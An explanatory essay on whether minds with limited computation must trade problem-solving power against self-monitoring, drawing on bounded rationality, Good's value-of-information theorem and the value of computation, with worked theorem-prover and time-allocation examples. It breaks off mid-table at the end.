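# Is there a trade-off between intelligence and self-monitoring in minds with limited computation?

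## What exactly is the question, and what would count as a trade-off?

People and machines all think with limited time, memory and energy. They spend some of these resources on the problem they are trying to solve, and they can spend some on self-monitoring, which means keeping track of how their own thinking is going and how far to trust it. Because both uses draw on the same resources, the question is whether a mind has to give up self-monitoring to get better at solving problems.

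Suppose a program gets 100 steps to prove each theorem. In one step it can write a line of proof or check a few earlier lines, and it scores a point only for a complete proof without mistakes. If it spends all 100 steps writing, suppose it finishes proofs for 80 out of 100 theorems, but 30 percent of those proofs contain a mistake. It then scores 56. If it instead reserves 15 steps for checking, it has 85 left for writing and repairs, and finishes only 70 proofs. Of these, 21 contain a mistake at first, but the checks lead it to repair 14, so it scores 63.

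The 100 steps are the program's *budget*, the total computation, time or memory that it can use on the task. Real systems have similar budgets. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) studies agents built on language models (the technology behind chatbots), in which a controller and the workers it directs share one budget of model calls.

Writing lines of proof is *object-level* work, which means thinking about the problem itself. *Meta-level* work is thinking about that thinking. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, place a "ground level" beneath both, where the agent acts on the world. For the theorem prover, this is handing in the proof. In their model, the meta level receives information about the object-level reasoning and controls it.

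One run of the program illustrates the remaining terms. At step 41 it rereads its latest lines, finds that line 38 does not follow from line 37, and lowers its confidence that the proof is sound. This is *self-monitoring*, which means tracking the state and reliability of one's own thinking while it runs. The program must then choose between fixing the line, checking further back and starting again. Deciding which computations to run and when to stop is *metareasoning*, and it depends on information from self-monitoring. By step 60, three attempts at a proof by induction have failed, and the program considers whether induction suits theorems of this kind, or whether the theorem is true at all. This is *self-reflection*, which means examining one's own methods, beliefs or goals and being ready to revise them.

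*Wisdom* is good judgement about hard, ill-defined problems, and it includes knowing one's limits and questioning one's aims. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) ties it to problems that analytic techniques cannot handle, for instance because the values at stake share no common scale. Wisdom has little bearing on the program's problem, because that problem has a definite right answer. It could help a mathematician decide whether to spend ten years of her life on the theorem.

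Writers in the field use these words differently. Cox and Raja apply "metareasoning" to monitoring and control together. Using it for the deciding alone is helpful because monitoring and deciding can fail separately. A program might find the bad line and hand in the proof anyway. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating language-model agents, identifies this as the "monitoring-without-control" case from the work of the psychologists Nelson and Narens. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) take a stricter view, counting the tracking of one's own state as metacognition (thinking about thinking) only if later evaluation or control can use the result. When computation is limited, a check that changes nothing uses up steps without earning points.

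Checking one's own proof is not clearly self-monitoring, since checking a stranger's proof would be ordinary object-level work. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) distinguishes a process, which just produces results, from awareness of the process, which means observing and modelling how it works. A program that checks its finished lines but learns nothing about its own habits is a borderline case. It monitors itself to the extent that it treats a bad line as evidence about its own reliability, for example by looking harder at other lines it wrote in the same way.

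### Rational choice on a finite machine

Judging whether checking is worth its steps requires a standard for good decisions. The classical standard is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If value is simply money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, its worth drops to zero.

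The rule ignores the work of applying it, which can be enormous. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered the seemingly far more modest demand that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. As few as 140 logically independent beliefs give 2<sup>140</sup> combinations to check, about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* estimates that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. Checking one's own beliefs is a form of self-monitoring, so at least one kind of complete self-monitoring requires more computation than any realistic mind has.

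In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the classical standard of rationality with one that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He treated an agent's own limits as part of the problem it faces, writing that some of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. How much a person can compute constrains her choices, much as her top running speed does. Simon later named this approach *bounded rationality*.

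His best-known example of it is *satisficing*, which means going through the options until one meets a preset threshold, the aspiration level, and then taking it. Simon's house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller can take the first that reaches this threshold, without first working out the odds on every later offer. Simon also applied the idea to chess. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> variations. By satisficing, looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

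Satisficing still takes a little metareasoning, since the seller has to compare each offer with the threshold and know when to stop. But it requires about as little computation as metareasoning can. Simon pointed out that his search procedure removes the need to estimate explicitly what further information would cost. Present-day software agents often face a fuller version of the problem. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as continuously deciding both what to do and how much computation to spend on deciding.

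Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, distinguishes two readings of "bounded rationality". On the first, the classical ideal remains the standard, and the bounds describe how far people fall short of it. On the second, resource limits help set a separate standard that is more appropriate for agents with those limits. The statistician I. J. Good made a related distinction between "type I" rationality, which leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes, and "type II", which includes them.

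### Two meanings of "maximising intelligence"

Maximising an agent's intelligence might mean spending every step on object-level work, as the theorem prover does when it writes for all 100 steps. Any check then takes a step away from writing, so maximising intelligence conflicts with self-monitoring by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. This is an odd goal, though, because the program that only writes scores 56, while the one that stops to check scores 63.

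More plausibly, the aim is the best results that the available computation allows. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if it does as well as possible given its computational resources. They compare whole programs, rather than single actions or pieces of reasoning, because programs are what a designer controls. They also explain that raw ability is the wrong measure, because a chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually and still be useless if it takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The definition doesn't fix how much of the best program's computation goes into monitoring. The share could be large or zero, depending on the machine and the problems, so under this meaning, whether intelligence and self-monitoring conflict is an open question.

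A definition can also rule out the conflict. Ji and colleagues reject the view that capability and governance compete, and they criticise research that treats monitoring as an optional extra. But they define *effective* self-governance as the kind that makes an agent's work on its task more reliable, useful and accountable, so monitoring that made the work worse would not count. They do allow that poor self-critique can steer a system away from a good answer, and this is the possibility that matters when computation is limited. Whether 15 steps of checking help the theorem prover depends on how many proofs it gets right with and without them.

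### Three claims of rising strength

People use "trade-off" for at least three different claims:

- Monitoring has an *opportunity cost*. The resources it uses could have done object-level work.
- There is a *performance trade-off*. More monitoring lowers results on the task, even after one counts its benefits.
- The trade-off is *forced*. No design could avoid it within the same budget.

The claim about opportunity cost is nearly undeniable. It needs little more than two assumptions that *Impossibility Results in AI* states, that an agent's computational resources are limited and that every process uses some of them. Icard suggests measuring opportunity cost by the value of whatever the agent would otherwise have done with the same resources. For the theorem prover, spending 15 steps on checking reduces the number of finished proofs from 80 to 70. But if the program completes a proof at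 step 60 and has nothing else to do, it can spend the remaining 40 steps on checking at no opportunity cost.

The score of 63 already reflects those ten lost proofs, so subtracting a penalty for the steps would count the same loss twice. Icard makes the general point that a separate penalty for using a resource is redundant once one has listed all the resource's relevant uses. When the budget is fixed, then, we only need to compare final scores.

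Opportunity cost does not, however, imply a performance trade-off, because resources used for self-monitoring may improve performance more than they would have elsewhere. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) note that resources irrevocably committed to metareasoning are unavailable for carrying out a solution. They also say that it may be best to devote a significant proportion of the total to metareasoning, while in other cases little or none is best.

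The theorem prover can go either way too. Let F be the number of proofs it finishes without checking and F′ the number with checking. Let e be the share of finished proofs that contain a slip, and r the share of those slips that checking leads it to repair. Checking raises the score when

F′ × (1 − e + re) > F × (1 − e).

The program that only writes finishes 80 proofs, while the one that also checks finishes 70 and repairs two thirds of its slips. They score equally at a slip rate of about 18 percent. At 30 percent, the program that checks scores higher. At 10 percent, the program that only writes scores 72, which the other could not match even if it caught every slip, because it finishes only 70 proofs. There is therefore a real performance trade-off on those easier theorems.

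In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) warn that a correlation across individuals can hide a trade-off or even reverse its apparent direction. If some theorem provers get 200 steps and others get 100, those with 200 may well check more and also score higher, even if checking lowers the score at each budget. Del Giudice and Crespi give an example from the brain. Better signalling between neurons takes more energy, yet people with higher intelligence scores tend to use less glucose in the brain on cognitive tasks, especially easy ones. The likely explanation, they suggest, is that these people's nerve fibres are in better condition and carry signals more efficiently, so the trade-off can still exist. A fair test of monitoring therefore holds the budget and the problems fixed and varies only the monitoring.

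If such a test does find that checking lowers the score, the fault may still lie in the program's design. In the theorem example with a 10 percent slip rate, suppose the program can write its lines in a tidier format without using extra steps, so that the same checks take 3 steps instead of 15. If 97 steps for writing and repairs are enough to finish 78 proofs, and checking still leads to the repair of two thirds of the slips, the score is about 75, compared with 72 for the program that only writes. The performance trade-off has disappeared without an increase in the budget. Del Giudice and Crespi report something similar for robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when things go wrong. Robustness usually requires extra machinery or time, but engineers can sometimes make a system more robust by rearranging the same components.

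In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues ask what a trade-off requires besides limited capacity. In their simplest example, an agent moves along a row of squares to collect two rewards. If both lie to the right, the rule "always move right" collects both. If there is one on each side, the agent has to switch direction, which takes one bit of information, and an agent with less capacity than that must give up one of the rewards. So limited capacity produces a trade-off only when the agent also has conflicting goals. Their model is about tasks in the world and does not let the agent manage its own capacity, so it applies to self-monitoring only by analogy, though the analogy seems useful. A theorem prover scored on correct proofs has a single goal, and checking is a means to it, so the best program would do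 whatever amount of checking maximizes its score.

The claim that the trade-off is forced therefore needs careful wording. It is trivially true if monitoring is pushed far enough, since a program that spends all 100 steps on checking has written nothing to check. The question worth arguing about is whether designs that score close to the best possible must cut their monitoring below some useful level. An experiment on one program can establish a performance trade-off for that program, and a single better design is enough to show that the trade-off was not forced. Showing that it was forced is harder, because it takes an argument that covers every program the budget could run.

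## Why would a rational agent ever choose not to think further?

If computation took no time or other resources, a theorem prover would have no reason to skip a check. In 1967, I. J. Good published a proof that information never lowers the expected utility of a decision if the agent gives up nothing to get and use it. So when self-monitoring leaves an agent worse off, either the agent gave something up to monitor itself or one of the proof's assumptions didn't hold.

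### When information is free

Suppose the theorem prover has finished a proof and must either hand it in or withhold it. Under harsher scoring than before, a sound proof earns 10 points, a faulty one loses 20, and withholding scores 0. If the program estimates a 70 percent chance that the proof is sound, handing it in is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, slightly better than withholding.

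Now suppose an infallible referee tells the program whether the proof is sound, without deducting any points. The program can then hand in the proof if it is sound and withhold it otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points, which is 6 more than it would average without the referee's report.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out Good's general argument in a few lines. Let *a* stand for the available actions, *e* for the possible results of an inquiry, P(e) for the probability of each result, and U(a, e) for the expected utility of an action given that result. An agent that decides now has to pick one action to cover every result. The best it can expect is

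max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) × U(a, e).

An agent that waits for the result can pick the best action for each one, and expects

Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) × max<sub>a</sub> U(a, e).

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. For any particular result, the best action given that result does at least as well as the single action that is best now. The second total, the expectation of a maximum, is therefore at least as large as the first, the maximum of the expectations. It is strictly larger if some possible result would make a different action better. Otherwise the two are equal. If faulty proofs lost no points, for example, withholding one would gain nothing, so the referee's report would have no value.

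Skyrms found a version of this result that predates Good's, in two unpublished manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. L. J. Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought the result almost obvious because a person who has made an observation is still "free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

One assumption of the proof is that the inquiry doesn't spoil the thing it inquires into. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs the match, he is sure it's dry because he lit it earlier to check. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to draw the right conclusion from what it learns and then act on it. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates his beliefs perfectly but then picks the worst option available, so better information makes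 him worse off.

Knowledge can also harm an agent because of how other people respond to it. Wheeler describes a game in which a player earns 2 if she doesn't know which of two situations she is in, but at most 1.5 if she does. She earns less because her opponent knows that she is informed, predicts how she will use the information, and changes his move. Wheeler argues that even an agent with no opponent can have reason to refuse free information if its beliefs are ranges of probability instead of exact numbers.

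For self-monitoring, the assumptions about the agent itself seem the most likely to fail. Watching its own reasoning might disrupt it, as lighting the match used it up. An agent that abandons good proofs whenever it looks at them again resembles the compulsive loser, and would do better not to look. But these are faults in how a particular agent monitors itself, unrelated to limits on computation. If its thinking used no resources and it faced no opponents, an agent without these faults could monitor itself as much as it liked and never do worse on average.

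### When thinking has a price

Good attached a condition to his own result. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, he recommends taking further evidence into account if one can ignore "the cost of collecting and using this evidence". The word "using" matters here because an agent may already have all the evidence it needs and still lack the time to think it through.

*The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) describes a traveller on her way to an appointment who finds two trains about to leave and doesn't know which one is hers. She could check a timetable upstairs, but both trains would leave before she finished reading it, and the next train would get her there late. If she boards the wrong train, she will miss the appointment altogether.

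Suppose arriving on time is worth 10 to her, arriving late 6, and missing the appointment 0. If the two trains seem equally likely to be the right one, a guess is worth 5 on average, so she should go upstairs and check the timetable, which is worth 6. If she is 70 percent sure of one train, boarding it is worth 7, so she should do that without checking. The timetable would still tell her which train is right, but the delay would lower her payoff by more than certainty would raise it.

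In 1971, Good named two standards of rationality: type I, which ignores the time and effort of thinking, and type II, which takes them into account. The two standards lead to different choices in such cases. In chess, the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play, so by the type I standard a player should always find a perfect move, however long the search takes. By the type II standard, a player with five minutes left on her clock may be rational to play a decent move at once and save her time for a harder position.

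Under type II rationality, an agent can stop thinking early and still be rational. Icard's *Resource Rationality* defines rationality as partly a matter of "knowing when to bypass more resource-intensive modes of thinking".

### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

Savage saw in 1967 that an agent can't achieve type II rationality by working out the benefit of further thinking, as Good did for information, and then subtracting the time and effort it takes. His example is a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi.

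Suppose she wins $10 for naming the digit correctly, and computing it would cost $20 in computer time. The sensible choice is to guess. She has a one in ten chance of being right, so the guess is worth $1, while computing the digit would lose her $10. Standard decision theory can't reproduce this reasoning. As Icard notes, it just recommends betting all the money on the correct digit, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know the digit.

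Under the rules of probability, a statement that follows logically from another must be at least as probable. Every digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so a person who is certain of the definition must be certain of every digit. Even for a digit she hasn't calculated, she may not give each of the ten possible values a probability of one tenth, because nine of them contradict the definition and must have probability zero. This assumes that she knows everything that follows from what she knows, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption rules out any uncertainty about mathematics.

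Good's formulas lead to an absurd conclusion if we assume logical omniscience: an agent should never calculate anything if calculating takes any time or effort. An inquiry has value only if the agent is unsure how it will come out, and a logically omniscient agent already knows the result of every calculation. The same conclusion follows from any theory that counts the time and effort of thinking but keeps this assumption.

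The theorem prover has the same problem when it must check the proof without the referee. The referee's report gave it new information, but when it rereads its own proof, it learns only what already followed from the lines it wrote and the rules of logic, both of which it has in memory. Some self-monitoring does produce ordinary information, such as a record of how long the last ten searches took. But an agent finds its own mistakes largely by working out what its existing beliefs imply, and an omniscient agent would have none to find.

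Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" that the attempt would lead to paradox. He had already suspected in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that treating calculation as another act to decide about would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", since that decision also takes calculation.

Icard separates two difficulties in these remarks. One is how to describe the beliefs of someone who knows what pi is but not its digits. The other is how to compare ways of deliberating that use different amounts of resources.

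### Probabilities that change through thought alone

Good answered the first difficulty by letting probabilities change without new evidence, and he called these *dynamic probabilities*. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes gets no new information about the pieces or the rules, yet she may go from thinking that a sacrifice probably fails to being sure that it wins. Before she studies it, her doubt is real and guides her choice, even though the answer is already fixed. If thinking changes probabilities as an experiment does, an agent can value thinking the same way it values an experiment.

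Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds under this extension, whether the new opinion comes from an experiment or a flash of insight. The agent only has to regard the coming change as genuine learning, which implies that its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with.

The theorem prover can satisfy this condition. Suppose that one rereading catches two thirds of faulty proofs and never flags a correct one. The program is now 70 percent confident in its proof. Rereading has a 20 percent chance of exposing a fault, which would reduce the program's confidence to zero. Otherwise its confidence will rise to 87.5 percent. The average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 87.5 = 70 percent, which equals its current confidence.

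If the program rereads the proof, it withholds it when it finds a fault and hands it in otherwise, which earns an average of 0.8 × (0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 20) = 5 points. Without rereading, it averages 1 point. Rereading therefore adds 4 points on average, before subtracting anything for the computation it uses, even though it brings in no outside information.

The condition also rules out some false monitoring. Suppose a program can predict that rereading a proof will always make it more confident, whether or not the proof is sound. Its expected confidence after rereading is then higher than its current confidence, so rereading can't count as learning. The program should either raise its confidence now or stop relying on rereading.

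Dynamic probabilities still break the standard rules while the thinking is unfinished, and Good looked for a way to reconcile them with those rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined an accomplice who knows the digit of pi and keeps it from you. You can coherently be uncertain about what the accomplice knows, even though you can't coherently be uncertain about the digit itself. The encyclopedia objects that this changes what you are uncertain about. The objection is logically fair, but it matters less to the gambler, who would win or lose the same money betting on the accomplice's answer as on the digit.

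Other writers keep logical omniscience as the ideal and measure how far a real thinker falls short of it. A different proposal counts a state of affairs as possible until the agent has found a contradiction in it, so the gambler may treat all ten digits as open until she has done the computation. None of these proposals has become standard, and the encyclopedia still describes the difficulties of avoiding paradox as formidable. But they are enough to let us sensibly discuss the value of unfinished thinking.

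### Hacking's scientist

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal issue, focusing mainly on practice. Scientists often have models too complicated to solve exactly, so they estimate the answer with random simulations, known as the *Monte Carlo* method. A scientist may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding whether to run a simulation that could take hours of computer time. In principle, she should also account for those ten minutes, and for the effort of deciding to spend them. Hacking thought she could safely stop counting there, because at that point "the cost of meta-thinking gets rounded off".

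Icard agrees about the scientist but asks how we know that meta-thinking will always take little enough effort to ignore. Hacking's example has only one level of meta-thinking, which happens to take little effort. Whether higher levels always take less effort is the problem of regress, which needs separate treatment.

To show that ordinary decision theory can handle a case like Hacking's, Icard builds a small model of one. A scientist has to tell the local authorities whether the roads will be icy, and the chances are even. A correct warning is worth 15 and a false one −20. A correct all-clear is worth 10 and a mistaken one −25. She can do any of the following:

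- Report at once. Her best guess is to issue the warning, which is worth −2.5 on average.
- Attempt an exact calculation at a cost of 2.5. There is a 60 percent chance that it never finishes and tells her nothing. If it does finish, its verdict is right 90 percent of the time.
- Run a simulation, also at a cost of 2.5, whose verdict is right 75 percent of the time.
- Spend 1 to find out whether the exact calculation would finish, then do the calculation if it would and the simulation if it wouldn't.

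With these figures, attempting the exact calculation straight away is worth −0.4 and the simulation 1.25. Finding out first is worth 2.35, the best of the four. (Icard's printed values for the simulation and for finding out first are lower because of a slip in the arithmetic, but the same plan wins.)

Finding out whether a calculation will finish is meta-level work. It tells the scientist nothing about the roads, but it helps her choose the better method. Compared with simply running the simulation, this benefit is worth 2.1 before subtracting the value of the computation the check uses. If that computation is worth 1, she should do the check, but if it is worth 3, it is no less rational to skip the check and simulate, and she should do that instead.

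### How much monitoring is worth paying for

The same reasoning applies to self-monitoring in general. Under type II rationality, an agent should monitor itself up to the point where the expected benefit of doing more equals the value of the resources it would use. The agent therefore has to track what is usually called the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from further thinking, minus the value of the resources that thinking uses.

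For the theorem prover, the first rereading is worth 4 points. If it finds no errors, the proof is more likely to be correct, so a second rereading that is equally good at catching errors is worth only about 1.7 points, and a third about 0.6. If the steps for each rereading could have earned 1 point on other theorems, the program should reread twice and then hand the proof in, even though almost 5 percent of proofs that pass both rereadings will still be wrong.

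The right number of rereadings depends heavily on the circumstances, as these variations on the example show:

| Confidence that the proof is sound | Loss from a faulty proof | Cost of each rereading | Most rereadings worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 70% | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 20 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 99% | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 1 | 3 |

A program good enough to be right 99 percent of the time should stop rereading if the penalty for a faulty proof stays at 20 points. But if its greater ability also brings it work where a faulty proof loses 2,000 points, it should reread up to three times, more than the weaker program did. A better problem solver can therefore rationally monitor itself either less or more than a weaker one, depending on the stakes and how much computation a check takes.

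In the last row, the second rereading is worth about 4.5 points and the first about 3.2. When benefits can rise before they fall, an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop too soon, because a single check might look like a waste even when several together would be worthwhile. Finding the best total amount of checking is a harder calculation, and it also uses up budget.

A mind can thus be Type II rational whether it monitors itself a little, a great deal or not at all, because under this standard monitoring matters only insofar as it improves decisions. A mind that also valued understanding itself for its own sake would have reason to spend more computation on monitoring.

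## How should a fixed budget be divided between solving and monitoring?

The value of computation is the difference between Good's two formulas, for deciding after an inquiry and for deciding now, minus the cost of the inquiry. For a computation *c* with possible results *r*, it is

VOC(c) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) × max<sub>a</sub> U(a, r) − max<sub>a</sub> U(a) − cost(c),

where U(a) is the expected utility of an action on the agent's present beliefs, and U(a, r) is its expected utility given the result.

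Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman define the quantity this way in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), and Horvitz had already separated the gain from the cost in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). The 1989 paper describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator, which is the right choice only if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. More computation gives a better estimate of that probability, but if her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. The extra computation is worth the delay only if it has a good enough chance of moving the estimate across the threshold.

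Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, uses a version for games that he had developed with Eric Wefald. Let α be the estimated value of the best move found so far. Studying some other move will change that move's estimated value to *x*, with probability density p(x). The expected benefit of studying it is

∫<sub>α</sub><sup>∞</sup> (x − α) p(x) dx.

The integral starts at α because the player changes her choice only if the other move overtakes the favourite. Suppose the favourite looks worth 6 and the other move 5, and a closer look has a one in four chance of raising the 5 to 8 and otherwise lowers it to 4. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 for the effort of looking leaves 0.3, so she should look. If looking could only move the estimate to 4.5 or 5.5, she would keep the favourite either way, and looking would be worth −0.2 even though she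 would learn something about the other move.

Russell's program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest positive net value, and makes its move when no computation has a positive net value. He tested it at Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. Against a version that looked six moves ahead, his program won six of eight games and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent estimating what each position was worth. But it examined only about one-sixtieth as many positions, so it could spend much longer on each one and still take less time overall.

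The formula above looks only one computation ahead. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) gives the full version, which includes the benefit of continuing optimally after *c* and subtracts the penalty for every computation that follows. This is usually too hard to calculate, so programs tend to use the one-step version. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that whenever the one-step version recommends more thinking, the best policy also thinks more, so the one-step version can stop too early but not too late. It also shows that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. If certainty would be worth 2 points and each computation subtracts 0.1, the best policy averages at most 20 computations.

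### When to stop solving

Horvitz and Breese apply the same reasoning to stretches of time instead of single computations. They divide the total time into three parts:

t = t<sub>e</sub> + t<sub>m</sub> + t<sub>mm</sub>.

Here t<sub>e</sub> is the time spent executing the solution, t<sub>m</sub> the time spent on metareasoning, and t<sub>mm</sub> the time spent choosing the split. In these models, t<sub>mm</sub> is a small constant because choosing the split only means putting a few numbers into a formula. The problem of regress is whether an agent can always choose this quickly. The calculations below leave out t<sub>mm</sub>.

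In their simplest model the agent can't improve its method and only decides when to stop. If it solves for *t* seconds, its net utility is

u = 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup> − ct.

A perfect answer is worth 1. The solving rate *k* determines how quickly the answer approaches perfection, and *c* is the price of each second of delay. With k = 0.1, every second of work removes about a tenth of the remaining shortfall, so the early seconds achieve the most. The agent should stop when one more second would improve the answer by exactly what it costs, which happens when ke<sup>−kt</sup> = c. The ideal time is therefore

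t* = ln(k/c) / k.

If delay reduces utility by *c* = 0.04 per second, the ideal time is 9.16 seconds and the net utility is 0.23. Doubling *c* to 0.08 reduces the ideal time to 2.23 seconds and the net utility to 0.02. Once *c* reaches *k*, even the first moment of thought loses as much utility as it gains, so the agent should act at once.

### Spending time to solve faster

Horvitz and Breese then let the agent use some of its time to find a better way of solving the problem. For example, a theorem prover might check which of its methods have worked on similar theorems before starting a proof. In their linear model, *m* seconds of this metareasoning raise the solving rate from *k* to *k* + *lm*, where *l* is the increase per second of metareasoning.

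They work out the best split when every second has a price. The example below doesn't appear in their paper. It puts their linear model under a hard limit of *T* seconds, with no price on time before the limit and no value in an answer after it. The agent spends *m* seconds on metareasoning and the other T − m on solving, so the quality of its answer is

1 − e<sup>−(k + lm)(T − m)</sup>.

Quality rises with the product (k + lm)(T − m), the solving rate multiplied by the solving time, so the agent only has to maximise this product. Starting from m = 0, a tiny amount of extra metareasoning adds to the product in proportion to lT, because it speeds up all the solving that follows. It subtracts in proportion to *k*, because it leaves less time to solve. Metareasoning is therefore worth starting only if lT is larger than *k*, which means that *T* must exceed k/l. Setting the derivative to zero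 gives the ideal amount:

m* = (T − k/l) / 2 if T > k/l, and m* = 0 otherwise.

The threshold k/l is how long the agent would have to spend on metareasoning to double its initial solving rate. With k = 0.1 and l = 0.02, it is 5 seconds.

| Budget T (seconds) | Ideal metareasoning (seconds) | Share of budget | Quality with no metareasoning | Quality with the ideal amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.330 | 0.330 |
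| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25% | 0.632 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 37.5% | 0.865 | 0.956 |

With a budget of 4 seconds, spending one second on metareasoning raises the solving rate from 0.10 to 0.12 but leaves only 3 seconds for solving. Quality drops from 0.330 to 0.302, which is a performance trade-off.

With 10 seconds in total, the agent's answer improves as it spends more time on metareasoning, up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond that the trade-off returns, and more metareasoning makes the answer worse, though it is still better than with none until the agent has spent 5 seconds, twice the ideal amount. At that point the agent solves twice as fast for half as long, so quality is back to 0.632, the same as with no metareasoning. An experimenter who compared only 0 seconds with 5 would conclude that metareasoning makes no difference, and one who compared 0 with 7 would find that it does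 harm.

So whether metareasoning lowers performance depends on how effective it is as well as on the budget. If *l* were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the threshold would be 2 seconds, and spending one second of a 4-second budget on metareasoning would raise quality from 0.330 to 0.362. The agent can therefore avoid the trade-off at 4 seconds if a design available to it has this higher *l*.

### What happens as the agent gets better at solving

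An agent can become a more powerful problem solver in several ways, and in this model they have different effects on metareasoning.

A faster computer speeds up solving and metareasoning equally. Doubling its speed is equivalent to doubling *T*, so the ideal share of time for metareasoning goes up. In the example, an agent with 10 seconds would increase that share from a quarter to three eighths.

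A better solving method may raise *k* without raising *l*. If *k* doubles to 0.2 while *l* stays at 0.02, the threshold rises to 10 seconds, and an agent with a 10-second budget should stop metareasoning. Its answers still improve, from 0.675 to 0.865. If it still spent 2.5 seconds on metareasoning, it would reach only 0.847.

Metareasoning might also multiply the solving rate instead of adding a fixed amount to it. For each second spent choosing a proof method, a strong prover could become 20 percent faster, just as a weak one does. Then *l* rises in proportion to *k*, so the threshold and the ideal split stay the same. To decide whether a more capable system should monitor itself less, a designer would have to find out which of these cases applies, which she can't infer from the budget alone.

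### Prices and targets instead of a deadline

The same model works if each second reduces utility by a fixed amount, c, instead of there being a hard time limit. With c = 0.04, the agent that could only choose when to stop worked for 9.16 seconds and achieved a net utility of 0.23. If it can also use metareasoning with l = 0.02, its best plan is about 3.5 seconds of metareasoning followed by 8.5 seconds of solving, which gives 0.28. It thinks for longer in total but spends slightly less time solving. Horvitz and Breese measure the value of being able to metareason by this kind of difference, here about 0.05 per problem.

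At c = 0.08, the ability to metareason has no value. The agent's best plan is still to solve for 2.23 seconds and act, because it has to stop long before metareasoning could make up for the time it takes. Greater time pressure can therefore rule out monitoring that would otherwise be well worth doing on the same problem.

Other tasks set a standard that the answer has to meet, and the agent wants to meet it as soon as possible. To reach quality *f*, the solving rate multiplied by the solving time must equal L = −ln(1 − f). The total time is then m + L/(k + lm), which is shortest when

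m* = (√(lL) − k) / l,

or when m = 0 if this is negative. (Horvitz and Breese print a different formula for *m*\*, but it doesn't follow from their own condition for the minimum.) With the same *k* and *l*, a standard of 0.9 calls for 5.7 seconds of metareasoning and 10.7 of solving, a total of 16.5 seconds. Without metareasoning, the agent would need 23. For any standard below about 0.39, it should start solving straight away. Higher standards thus favour more metareasoning for the same reason as longer deadlines: there is more solving to speed up.

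### When metareasoning runs out of improvements

Under the linear model, the hundredth second of metareasoning adds as much speed as the first. This is why the ideal share of time for metareasoning rises toward one half as the budget grows. The assumption is hard to believe for large budgets, because few real methods can be improved indefinitely.

However metareasoning improves the solving rate, the agent should stop when another moment of it would raise that rate by the same percentage as it shortens the remaining time. In the 10-second example, this happens at 2.5 seconds, when one more second would add 0.02 to a rate of 0.15 and use up 1 of the remaining 7.5 seconds, both changes of about 13 percent. If the improvements shrink as metareasoning continues, the agent reaches this point earlier.

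Suppose metareasoning starts out exactly as effective as before but can never do more than double the solving rate. One formula with this property is

rate = k × (1 + m / (m + 5)).

The threshold is still 5 seconds, because the first moment of metareasoning is as useful as it was in the linear model. Above the threshold, the ideal split is quite different:

| Budget T (seconds) | Ideal share, linear benefit | Ideal metareasoning, saturating benefit (seconds) | Ideal share, saturating benefit |
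|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 25 | 40% | 3.7 | 15% |
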